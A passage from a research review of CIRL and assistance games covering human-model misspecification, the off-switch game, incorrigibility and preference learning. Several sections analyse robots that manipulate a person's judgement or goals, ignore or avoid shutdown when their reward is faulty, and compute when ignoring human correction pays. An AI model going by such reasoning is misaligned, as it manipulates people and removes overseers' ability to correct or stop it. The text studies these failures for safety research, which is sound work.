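2. pragmatic robot, people showing;
3. literal robot, people doing;
4. pragmatic robot, people doing.

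The theorem's main claim concerns the difference between the two mismatched pairs, the first and fourth, which was statistically significant. That claim does not cover the difference between the first and second-to-last pairs. Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should read actions literally whichever kind of person it meets.

When people were teaching, however, the difference between the two robots was not significant. The safer conclusion is that expecting teaching brought no detectable benefit even then.

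The people in this experiment were also teaching another person, not a robot, and got no feedback on what the learner had understood. The test depends on one model of teaching with one group of settings. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) chose these settings in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* to make simulated routes look like people's routes, not to help a robot draw accurate conclusions from them.

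The same 2018 paper also contains contrary evidence. Ho and colleagues showed the recorded routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some of these observers were told that their partner was trying to show them the colours. Their odds of judging correctly were about 1.14 times those of the other observers, with no sign that this depended on whether the demonstrator had really been trying to show the colours. The effect was small and only just significant, and the instruction may have made people pay closer attention. Still, the result suggests that expecting to be taught need not harm a human observer's judgement.

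### Why the pragmatic robot did worse than expected

With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected from the theory. Its trouble with real teachers therefore came from how they differed from the simulated ones. Milli and Dragan suspected that people trying to teach were sometimes literal, and tested two versions of this idea.

Milli and Dragan first assume that each person is either literal or pedagogic throughout. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of those demonstrating it. When they simulated a group in which 70% of people were pedagogic, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

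In the second version, a person switches between the two models from step to step, following the pedagogic one with probability α. The single value that best fit everyone was 0.5, with which the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. But individuals varied widely, and when the simulation used each person's own best-fitting α, accuracy again fell to 90%.

Even a mixture with α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted people's actions much better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and mixing in a little of the other model raises those probabilities.

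Mixtures don't fully explain the result. They lowered the pragmatic robot's performance by about ten percentage points in simulations, but it still beat the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to those departures, which is their main reason for preferring it. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one task and one model of teaching, and a different model might have explained more of the result.

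### A better prediction can lead to a worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, the step-by-step mixture, but the robot did no better. They explain that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want.

Their proof uses two goals, three possible actions and nine observations:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
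|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first model matches these frequencies exactly. The second matches them for goal A but reverses them for goal B, giving action 2 a probability of 2/3 and action 3 a probability of 1/3. The nine observed actions are four times as likely under the first model as under the second.

Both models identify the goal with certainty after action 1 or action 3, so only action 2 separates them. With equal starting beliefs, the first model leaves the robot at even odds after action 2, while the second gives goal B a probability of 2/3. Action 2 appeared once with A and twice with B, so the first model gives the three true goals a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and the second gives them (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

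The second model does better here only because the robot's starting belief is wrong. Goal B accounts for six of the nine cases, and the model's error happens to offset the robot's even odds. With the right starting belief, the first model would give the same answer after action 2. This can't explain the grid experiment, where each person faced all eight reward functions once, so equal starting beliefs were correct. But the general point doesn't depend on this example, because a model might predict the length and shape of people's routes very well and still be wrong about the few steps that depend on which colours are safe.

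*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds a similar asymmetry in a different kind of mistake, where the robot is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a robot watches someone buy peanuts and wrongly concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer nuts. Some errors about a person's options do much less harm than others, and the paper suggests that designers might deliberately err towards the less harmful kind. Milli and Dragan recommend the literal robot for much the same reason.

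### Learning how each person teaches

The robot could also avoid committing itself to either assumption. Losey and O’Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, have it keep a joint belief about what the person wants (θ) and how she teaches (φ). After each action u in situation x, it updates both:

new b(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · π(u | x; θ, φ)

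where π is the probability that someone with that goal and that way of teaching would take the action.

They simulated a robot that has to learn which screws count as short. In each round, the person points to one short screw, and the robot then sorts ten. Some people tend to choose a screw close to the cut-off, which is informative, and others choose any short screw. Across 100,000 simulated people, the robot with the joint belief made fewer errors on average than robots that assumed one way of teaching. In another test, 90% of people gave informative hints, but the robot initially considered both habits equally likely. Over time, it still did better than a robot that assumed everyone gave informative hints.

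This takes several rounds. After a single hint, the robot does no better than one that averages over the two ways of teaching. The block task allows only one informative move, so there the robot can at most interpret a block at the side as a T when it believes more than half of people teach. It would then only match the better of the two fixed robots.

The simulated people also followed one of two habits that the robot had been given as possibilities. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that real people act in ways that no one has modelled, and a robot can't learn a way of teaching that isn't among the possibilities it was given.

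### Robustness or control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy is the wrong test. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the result.

The block task partly supports them. The pragmatic robot always puts the last block at the side, so the human's block determines the shape, whereas the literal robot with a starting belief of 0.2 builds an L regardless.

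This control is especially valuable if the robot's starting belief is wrong. Suppose the robot believes that 20% of people want a T, but the true share is f, and nobody teaches. The literal robot earns 2(1 − f) on average and the pragmatic robot earns 1 + f, so in this task the pragmatic robot is better whenever f is above 1/3. Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the robot responds perfectly to the human it expects, which requires the right starting belief. The literal robot is still safer against errors about how people teach.

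However, a person can use this control only if she can find out how the robot interprets her actions. Otherwise the robot may respond to a signal she never meant to send.

If she uses the robot repeatedly and sees what it builds, she may work out the convention, as Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* players seemed to do with their partners' habits. At a starting belief of 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns 0.4 less per round than the literal one until she learns the convention, and 0.4 more afterwards. If learning takes her five rounds, the pragmatic robot has earned more in total from the eleventh round on.

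In apprenticeship learning she has much less chance to do so. The robot may act long after the lesson, perhaps where she can't see it, and she may not find out that it misunderstood her until it has done damage. A literal reading is easier to defend there, particularly if the robot can wait for more evidence before it acts. But when people can see the result at once and mistakes do little harm, the pragmatic robot's greater responsiveness may be worth some early misunderstandings.

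Neither paper tests this. The people in Milli and Dragan's data never saw what a learner inferred from their routes, so they could not adjust, and Lazarski and Fisac's humans were simulations that followed the convention from the start. An experiment could settle the matter by letting people work with both robots over many rounds, without explaining either one, and measuring how quickly they learned to get what they wanted.

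Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human instead, by building robots that are easier to teach, and say that simpler robots might be better for this reason. Their ranking gives this some support, because a person who learns to teach a literal robot never does worse than before, while making the robot pragmatic can make results worse. But in the block task, at a starting belief of 0.2, even a perfect teacher does no better with the literal robot than someone who isn't teaching.

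## The view that a fallible human cannot be treated as an optimal teacher

The people in Milli and Dragan's data knew the reward function and could see the whole grid, but outside experiments people are often confused, uninformed or deceived. Critics of CIRL argue that its robot would then make systematic errors, because it interprets each action as part of an optimal joint plan even when it can predict that the person won't follow one.

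The objection developed at a colloquium that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in Berkeley in the summer of 2016. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the CIRL paper and a talk by Hadfield-Menell on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down) inspired a lot of discussion, and participants then looked for cases in which CIRL would fail. They accepted that the robot could cope with random human mistakes and slight biases, but found three cases in which other kinds of error would mislead it, even if it had a correct model of the world and gave some probability to the best reward function.

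### Three people the robot would misread

Suppose a person has circular preferences. She takes A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered two options at a time. When offered all three, she takes A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Under θ₀, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5. Under θ₁, B and C swap values. The robot loses 1 point if it offers all three options and loses nothing if it offers any two.

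If the robot assumes she will take the best option available, it expects 10 points from offering B and C, 9 from offering all three, and 7.5 from either of the other pairs. So it offers B and C. She takes B, and the robot concludes that θ₀ is true.

| Options offered | What she takes | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | θ₀ |
| A and C | C | Nothing, since both reward functions predict C |
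| A and B | A | Neither reward function explains the choice |
| All three | A (1/6), B (1/3) or C (1/2) | θ₀ after B, θ₁ after C, no explanation for A |

If she had been offered all three options, she would most often have chosen C, which points to θ₁. What the robot learns depends on the options it offers, and it selects them on the assumption that her preferences are consistent. The participants wanted a robot that would stay uncertain about someone like her and look for better evidence.

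The next example is a person who wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot knows the solution and knows that she will give up without help. But in an optimal joint plan, anyone who wanted the solution would find it, so the robot takes her giving up as proof that she didn't want it. The robot therefore never gives a hint if doing so carries any penalty.

Suppose she is equally likely to want the solution or not, it is worth 10 points if she wants it and nothing if she doesn't, and giving a hint loses 1 point. The hint is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points on average, but the robot doesn't give it. Allowing for random mistakes hardly helps, because even if the robot expects her to be noisily rational with β = 1, her giving up lowers its belief that she wanted the solution from 1/2 to about 1 in 11,000.

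The case that most frightened the participants was one of manipulation, in which a robot builds houses that a person then approves or has torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80% of the time, and she can see any flaws. It can also build in a manipulative way that always hides any flaws. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and a house she rejects is worth 0. The robot isn't sure how she feels about manipulation. A manipulative house that she approves is worth −100 under θ₀ and 11 under θ₁.

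Building openly earns 8 points on average. If the robot assumes optimal play, it expects her to reject a manipulative house under θ₀ and approve it under θ₁, which averages 5.5 points if the two are equally likely. It would therefore build openly if it were building only one house. But it would also learn from her verdict on a manipulative house which reward function is true, and could do what suits her from then on. With these payoffs and no discounting, starting with a manipulative house earns more in expectation if the robot expects to build three or more houses (24.5 points against 24 for three).

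The real person doesn't notice the hidden flaws, so she approves the house. The robot concludes that she likes manipulation and builds the other two houses the same way. If θ₀ is true, she ends up with −300.

### Using one model to predict and another to interpret

In each example, the robot predicts the person's actions using a realistic model of her but interprets them as if she played optimally. An obvious reply is that it should use the realistic model for both. A robot that knows she will approve any manipulative house learns nothing from her approval. If it thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike manipulation, it expects −44.5 points from such a house, and it would build one only if it was already more than 97% sure that she liked manipulation. Similarly, a robot that knows she can't solve the puzzle alone will give her the hint.

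A discussion of a later post supports this reply. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, had raised the worry that CIRL gives a robot reasons to manipulate what it learns. In the thread *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a commenter answers that one would "have to really stretch" to write an implementation with these problems. The thread describes a robot that doesn't know whether someone wants a delivery at home or at the office. It can maximise

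I<sub>u</sub>u + I<sub>v</sub>v

where u scores delivery to her home, v scores delivery to her office, and one of the indicators I<sub>u</sub> and I<sub>v</sub> is 1 while the other is 0. Everything then depends on how the designer defines the indicators. If they stand for where she already wants the parcel, the robot gains nothing by changing her mind. If they stand for what she will say when asked, it can gain by influencing her answer.

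The colloquium examples therefore count against a robot that computes the optimal pair of policies and assumes that the person follows her half of it, but not against every robot that learns from a person in an assistance game. However, a realistic model of the person is harder to supply than the reply suggests. The planning method of Malik and colleagues allows for mistakes, but it still assumes that the person has full information about the state of the world. That assumption suits someone who can tell what is best and sometimes slips, but it suits the puzzle-solver and the home-buyer badly, because they choose wrongly out of ignorance.

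### A robot that decides which goal the person pursues

Hidden flaws mislead the home-buyer without changing her values, but the robot in Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* can change what a person tries to achieve. The robot moves first and can take a manipulative action, such as tricking or drugging her. She then pursues one goal if it does and another if it doesn't. Suppose the robot could earn 9 points by helping with the goal she would have after manipulation and 5 by helping with the other. If it scores itself by whichever goal she ends up pursuing, it will manipulate her to earn the higher score.

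The robot could instead treat the human's behaviour as partly irrational and look for her true goal. To do that, it would have to recognise which of its own actions are manipulative, and Armstrong points out that a robot able to do so would not have had the problem in the first place.

The robot could also treat her as a rational person with a compound goal of pursuing one thing if manipulated and another if not. On this interpretation, she is signalling a goal she has had all along, and the robot is only learning it. Armstrong objects that she has no such goal. The robot also still chooses which half of the goal she pursues, and its choice depends on how it scales the two halves. If it halves the scores for the manipulated goal, the 9 points become 4.5 and leaving her alone looks better, although her behaviour would be the same under either scale. The designer's prior over possible scales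 would thus decide whether the robot manipulated her.

The person could partly protect herself against manipulation by using an earlier action to tell the robot which goal she endorses. This can work only if she knows that the manipulation is possible and has enough moves available to express a preference about it.

A reader of the post asks whether any of this is a serious failing, since an AI can hardly work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself. That is a fair question about a person whose goals are unsettled, but the home-buyer knows exactly what she wants and is missing a fact about the house that the robot has.

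### When listening stops paying

A robot with a realistic model of human error may have reason to ignore people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a game where a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is uncertain. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

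Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns 2 points on average. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting earns

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 at e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better for her by not asking.

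Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational person's decision than by acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because it can learn which from the person's decision. If the person pressed the off switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait. As an example of a person not worth waiting for, they describe a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car doesn't need the child's decision to determine what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

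The robot should tolerate less error as it becomes more confident. The next table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −10 and varies the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

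This means that the more a robot has learned from a person, the less reason it has to let her correct it. A larger possible loss gives it more reason to do so. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 but −100 otherwise, waiting for her decision is better until she errs about 34% of the time, rather than 5%.

For a belief in the shape of a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the advantage of waiting as

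Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions track her interests, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If her decisions don't track her interests, π′ averages zero and waiting has no advantage.

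In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, even though a very uncertain robot might seem safest because it always waits. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief and for different error rates on good and bad actions. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability e₁ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability e₂, waiting in the original example earns the robot 6(1 − e₁) − 4e₂. A nervous person who stops every bad action and half of the good ones is still worth asking, because waiting for them earns 3 points. Waiting for someone who allows every action earns 2, the same as not asking.

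The robot can also misjudge how reliable she is. In the original example, if it treats a person who decides at random as infallible, it waits and earns 1 point instead of 2. If it treats an infallible person as random, it acts at once and earns 2 points instead of 6, so trusting her too little is the worse mistake. But if the action is good with probability 0.95, trusting her too much loses 4.5 points and trusting her too little loses only 0.5. A robot that is justifiably confident in its action should therefore guard more against trusting people too much.

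### A faulty reward function

Carey (2017) attacks that proviso in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Designers are fallible too, and Carey considers a robot that learns θ correctly but has a programming error in the function that turns θ into a reward.

In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 points if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person recommends an action, and the robot decides. The robot's reward function is correct in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it score the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 points if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends.

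The fault and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, because a working robot that follows good advice earns only 1.5 points on average. The average score for the whole game is about −1.05.

Better teaching doesn't help here. If the person conveys her reward parameter perfectly, so that the faulty robot is certain θ is 1, the robot will expect 54 points from the action that will lose her 50.

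Adding an off switch doesn't help either if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot values being off at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more, so it ignores the order to shut down. The theorem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the value of its actions. Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to shut down on request. The person first recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown. By then a working robot has earned 1 point, while a faulty one stops at 0, so the average is 0.9.

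Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, because the faulty robot expects to gain by avoiding it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down when nothing is wrong. Carey also tries to make the robot indifferent by giving it as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get otherwise. In his version, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

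He also examines a safeguard that Milli and co-authors proposed, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted the person's choices well. This safeguard fails if the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot will then predict the person's choice correctly every time, pass the trial, and carry out the bad action.

Carey's example shows only that such failures are possible, and it depends on a robot that never considers that its reward function might be wrong. If the robot gave the faulty version its true probability of 10%, then at θ = 1 it would value the risky action at 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 54 = −39.6 and choose the safe one. Carey anticipates this reply and argues that a robot protected in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason over all possible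 worlds and values. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module whose code people can verify. That seems right for an off switch, which has to work when everything else has failed, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do the rest of the time.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already noted this debate over whether the robot's uncertainty about its reward is "a feature" or "a bug". *Human Control* (2023) has since proved that a CIRL robot respects shutdown under four conditions. The robot must know what the person values, know everything she has observed, and be able to carry out the shutdown, and she must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed. These conditions are demanding because the robot must have finished learning her values before the guarantee applies, and asking for an unneeded shutdown is the most natural kind of mistake for her to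 make.

### Behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

If the robot needs a realistic model of human error, it cannot learn one just by watching people, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns what she wants into what she does. Applying p to R produces her behaviour, or policy π. The robot observes only π and has to infer both R and p from it.

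Suppose someone eats cake whenever she can. At least three pairs produce this behaviour:

- she likes cake, and her planner picks what she likes best;
- she hates cake, and her planner picks what she likes least;
- she has no preferences, and her planner makes her eat cake regardless.

No observation of her actions can rule out the second pair, absurd as it sounds, because reversing both the sign of every reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged in every possible situation. This is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, where a robot can often narrow down the reward function by watching someone in new surroundings. If her true rewards run from −10 to 10, a robot that accepts the reversed pair will pursue the outcome worth −10 to her.

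*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that the result holds because the pair (R, p) contains strictly more information than the robot can observe. The pair determines the behaviour, but different pairs can produce the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, as the paper's title indicates. The reversed pair is barely more complex to describe than the true one, since it adds only two minus signs. The explanation that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does may well be simpler than the truth, because it leaves out her biases.

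The three colloquium examples are everyday cases of the same problem. The person who gives up on the puzzle either doesn't want the solution or can't find it, and the home-buyer either likes manipulation or has missed the flaws. For convenience, Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who sometimes chooses wrongly as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite utility function, because the two behave identically.

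### Whether deliberate signalling escapes the result

A CIRL human can deliberately tell the robot what she wants, but her signals are also behaviour produced by her planner. A robot that considers the reversed pair possible must also allow that she might reverse her messages. The maze code from Hadfield-Menell's interview had the same ambiguity, because the moves alone don't determine whether left means 0 or 1.

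Signalling therefore reduces the extra assumption but doesn't remove it. To learn from a code, the robot needs to know what a few symbols mean and to assume that the human is using them sincerely and correctly, whereas learning from ordinary behaviour requires a theory of how people go wrong in everything they do. People can also write down the code's convention beforehand and test it on messages whose meaning both sides know.

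The drawback of signalling is that a person can convey only what she thinks she wants. Her ordinary behaviour, interpreted with the right theory of error, could reveal a preference that she had never put into words or was mistaken about.

A person can also signal which of her actions are mistakes. In the post *three anchorings number attitude and taste*, Armstrong argues that the missing assumptions can't come from observation, and that their most promising source is the models people have of themselves and one another. He takes some hope from the fact that people very often agree about when someone is being irrational. If a woman tells a robot that she procrastinates and wishes she didn't, she gives it information about her planner that it couldn't get by watching her, though it still has to assume that she is right about herself.

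*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tries two other assumptions. The first is that the robot initially sees people perform tasks whose rewards it already knows. It can then learn how they plan and use that fixed model to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. For example, a designer could show the home-buyer test houses with known flaws and see which flaws she misses. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistake in the new task. The second is that people are close to optimal, so the robot starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit what they do. That would rule out the cake-hater, but it risks mistaking real biases for preferences.

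### When a known error is informative

If the robot has the right model of a person's errors, it can learn more from those errors than from perfect behaviour. Procrastination is a good example, and *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists it among the irrationalities that are hard to describe as true preferences plus noise.

Suppose a chore takes a person 1 point of effort today and brings a benefit tomorrow worth either 2 or 10 points. A rational person does the chore in both cases, so watching her doesn't reveal which benefit she expects. But suppose she values tomorrow's benefits at only a quarter of their worth. She then puts the chore off if the benefit is 2, which feels like 0.5, and does it if the benefit is 10, which feels like 2.5. A robot that accounts for her bias can infer from a single day whether the benefit is 2 or 10.

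The same robot can reach a badly wrong conclusion if its estimate of the bias is slightly off. Suppose the benefit is 10 and she counts tomorrow at 0.095 of its value, so that the benefit feels like 0.95 and she puts the chore off. If the robot used the correct figure, it would expect her to put the chore off whether the benefit was 10 or 2, and its belief in the larger benefit would stay at 0.5. But if its estimate is 0.105, only 0.01 too high, it expects a benefit of 10 to feel like 1.05, enough to make her act. When she doesn't, it becomes certain, wrongly, that the benefit is only 2.

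Allowing for random mistakes makes the inference much less fragile. The next table shows the probability the robot assigns to the larger benefit after one delay, starting from even odds. In the last column, the robot assumes she is noisily rational (β = 5) about the values as she feels them.

| Weight the robot thinks she gives tomorrow | Belief if it expects no random mistakes | Belief if it expects some |
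|---|---|---|
| 0.095 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.105 | 0 | 0.31 |

When the model includes random mistakes, the small error changes the robot's belief by only 0.05. The robot can also recover over time. If she is noisily rational in this way, she does the chore on about 44% of days, which is far closer to the 56% the robot expects if the benefit is 10 than to the 2% it expects if the benefit is 2.

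Adding noise to the robot's model can't compensate for leaving her bias out altogether. Suppose the robot assumes that she gives tomorrow its full weight but makes random mistakes, with β = 5. It then expects her to delay less than 1% of the time if the benefit is 2, and almost never if it is 10. One delay is enough to convince it that the benefit is 2. She delays on more than half of all days, so further observation makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

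## Does the human know its own utility function?

Even a robot with a perfect model of a person's biases can learn only what she is able to convey. CIRL assumes that the human sees θ at the start of the game, and Hadfield-Menell admitted to Filan that this looks doubtful if θ is a fixed and complete account of what she wants. She may not yet know what she likes, may never have thought about the situations the robot will meet, or may be unable to see the facts her preferences depend on.

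### Finding out by trying

Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, changes one rule of CIRL so that neither player knows θ at first. The human learns about θ only from the rewards she receives, and the robot sees her actions but not her rewards.

In Chan's simplest example, a person drinks either tea or coffee every morning. One is worth 1 point to her and the other 0, but she doesn't know which. She loses 0.1 points for the effort if she makes the drink herself. If she knew which drink she preferred, the robot should watch her choose once and then make that drink every day. When she doesn't know, her first choice is random, so under this plan there is a 50% chance that the robot makes her the wrong drink every day. The totals below are calculated from these payoffs over 15 days, the length of Chan's experiments.

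| What the robot does | Average reward per day, in the long run | Total over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her first choice every day | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Never helps | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Makes a drink on day 1, watches her choose on day 2, then copies her | 1.0 | 14.4 |

In the best plan, the robot helps her find out what she likes before letting her signal it. Most of the gain comes from waiting, since a robot that did nothing for two days and then copied her second choice would reach 14.3.

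Some people would never learn their own utility function by themselves. Chan describes a person choosing between two drinks who expects the worst of any drink she hasn't tried, so she sticks with the one she had first, even if it gives her no utility. A robot breaks this habit by making her both drinks.

### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this problem in a simpler setting where they can prove theorems. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot-machine levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round:

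1. the human suggests a lever;
2. the robot pulls that lever or a different one;
3. the human sees which lever the robot pulled and what it paid, while the robot never sees the payment.

They measure the result by regret, the sum of μ* − μ over all rounds, where μ* is the average payment of the best lever and μ is that of the lever the robot pulled.

The robot can easily help a human who already knows the best lever and suggests it more often than any other. It pulls the lever she has suggested most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. If two levers pay 0.8 and 0.5 on average and she suggests the better one 70% of the time, the limit is about 3.6 points. If a player has to learn what the levers pay by trying them, her expected regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

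Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can still bring the average regret per round down to zero if she is instead learning, and most often suggests the lever with the best record so far. The robot has to keep pulling every lever, though less and less often, so that she keeps getting evidence about all of them. The rest of the time, it pulls the lever she has suggested most often.

A robot that only follows the human's most frequent suggestion can fail permanently, because it may mistake one unlucky experience for a settled preference. Suppose one lever always gives 1/2 a point, and another gives 1 point on 80% of pulls and nothing on the rest. If her first pull of the second lever gives nothing, its average reward is lower, so she goes back to suggesting the first. Once the robot also pulls only the first lever, she never sees anything that could change her mind, and from then on the pair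 earns an average of 0.3 points less per round than it could.

### A poor strategy that reveals a good deal

Chan and colleagues found that a person who learns worse alone can be easier to help than one who learns better. Their example is a person who follows a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, sticking with a lever that has just paid and switching to another at random after one that hasn't. She never settles on the best lever, because even one that pays 90% of the time eventually fails, and then she switches.

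But the robot can work out every payment from her suggestions. Suppose it pulls lever 2. She suggests lever 2 next if it paid and a different lever if it didn't. The robot can therefore play as well as a program that sees the payments directly.

In simulations with four levers and 50 rounds, this strategy had a regret of about 7 without the robot's help and 3.5 with it. The best strategy for playing alone, the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. The small gap remained because the researchers could compute the robot's policy only approximately.

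In this example, she reveals information through a simple habit, without deliberately teaching. The robot can use that information because it knows the habit and is free to ignore her suggestions. The strategy is less useful in other versions of the game, where her own choices take effect, because each informative switch may mean pulling a bad lever.

Chan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much she must reveal. If there are N levers and the robot is to pull a wrong one with probability at most f, her suggestions must carry at least

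(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits about which lever is best. With 100 levers and f = 5%, that is about 5.3 bits. Among the strategies they simulated, those that revealed more in the first five rounds had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

The robot also needs to know that she is learning. The next table shows how much its help changed the total reward under different assumptions about her.

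| How she learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows | Robot assumes she mostly picks the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each lever as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours levers that might be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
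| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A robot that assumed the human already knew what she liked did worse than no help in four of the five cases. The robot in the last column had the wrong model of most of these people, but it still helped everyone except the Gittins player, who had almost nothing to gain. A rough model of how the human learns may therefore be enough, although other wrong models did harm.

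In one version, the robot chose in each round whether to pull a lever itself or let the human pull one. It learned to try levers for her first, then watch what she chose, and finally pull the lever she seemed to prefer. It began by trying levers only when it expected her to be learning.

All of these people were simulated. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan regards the harm from ignoring learning as the main result and says a simple test on real human data would have made the paper much stronger. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* paired real people with several programs. The teams could do better than either the person or the program alone, and the programs that played best alone were not necessarily the best partners. Another extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021),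 gives the robot a way to correct for a person who avoids risky levers.

### Watching someone improve

A person who is still learning can sometimes reveal more about her preferences than one who is fully informed. Giles and Chan (2020) show this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* with an example of two actions. One usually brings an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped.

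Suppose she gains 1 point from the fruit she likes and loses 1 from the other, and is noisily rational with β = 2. If she knows the odds, she takes the action that favours her fruit 96% of the time at ε = 0.1, 69% at ε = 0.4, and 50% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, neither action is better for her, so an observer learns nothing about her taste from her choices.

Now suppose she judges each action only by what it has brought her. After an action brings the fruit she likes, she repeats it 88% of the time, and after it brings the other fruit, only 12%. These rates hold at any ε, even when the action has no effect on the fruit. The robot learns from how her behaviour changes after each result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) treats the general problem the same way, by looking for the reward function that explains each improvement in a learner's policy.

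Giles and Chan also simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the robot began with a 4% belief in the right one. At β = 2, a person still learning the grid could be more informative than one who already knew it, but at β = 10 the learner was less informative. A robot that mistook one kind of person for the other barely improved on 4% after 181 demonstrations. Wrong assumptions about the details of the person's learning usually did less harm. In one case, the robot's belief in the right reward function reached at least 20% under most of the settings it could have assumed.

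The errors were worst in the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before they are recorded, as is already common. Practice is an easy remedy when the task is small enough to try out, but it doesn't help with situations people can't rehearse.

### Situations nobody has thought about

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the limits on deliberate communication come largely from human cognition. Specifying a system means saying, in effect, what it should do after anything it might observe. Doing that properly would require considering all of those possibilities, which no person can do. Some situations are so unfamiliar that a person could form a view only by living through them or finding a good analogy.

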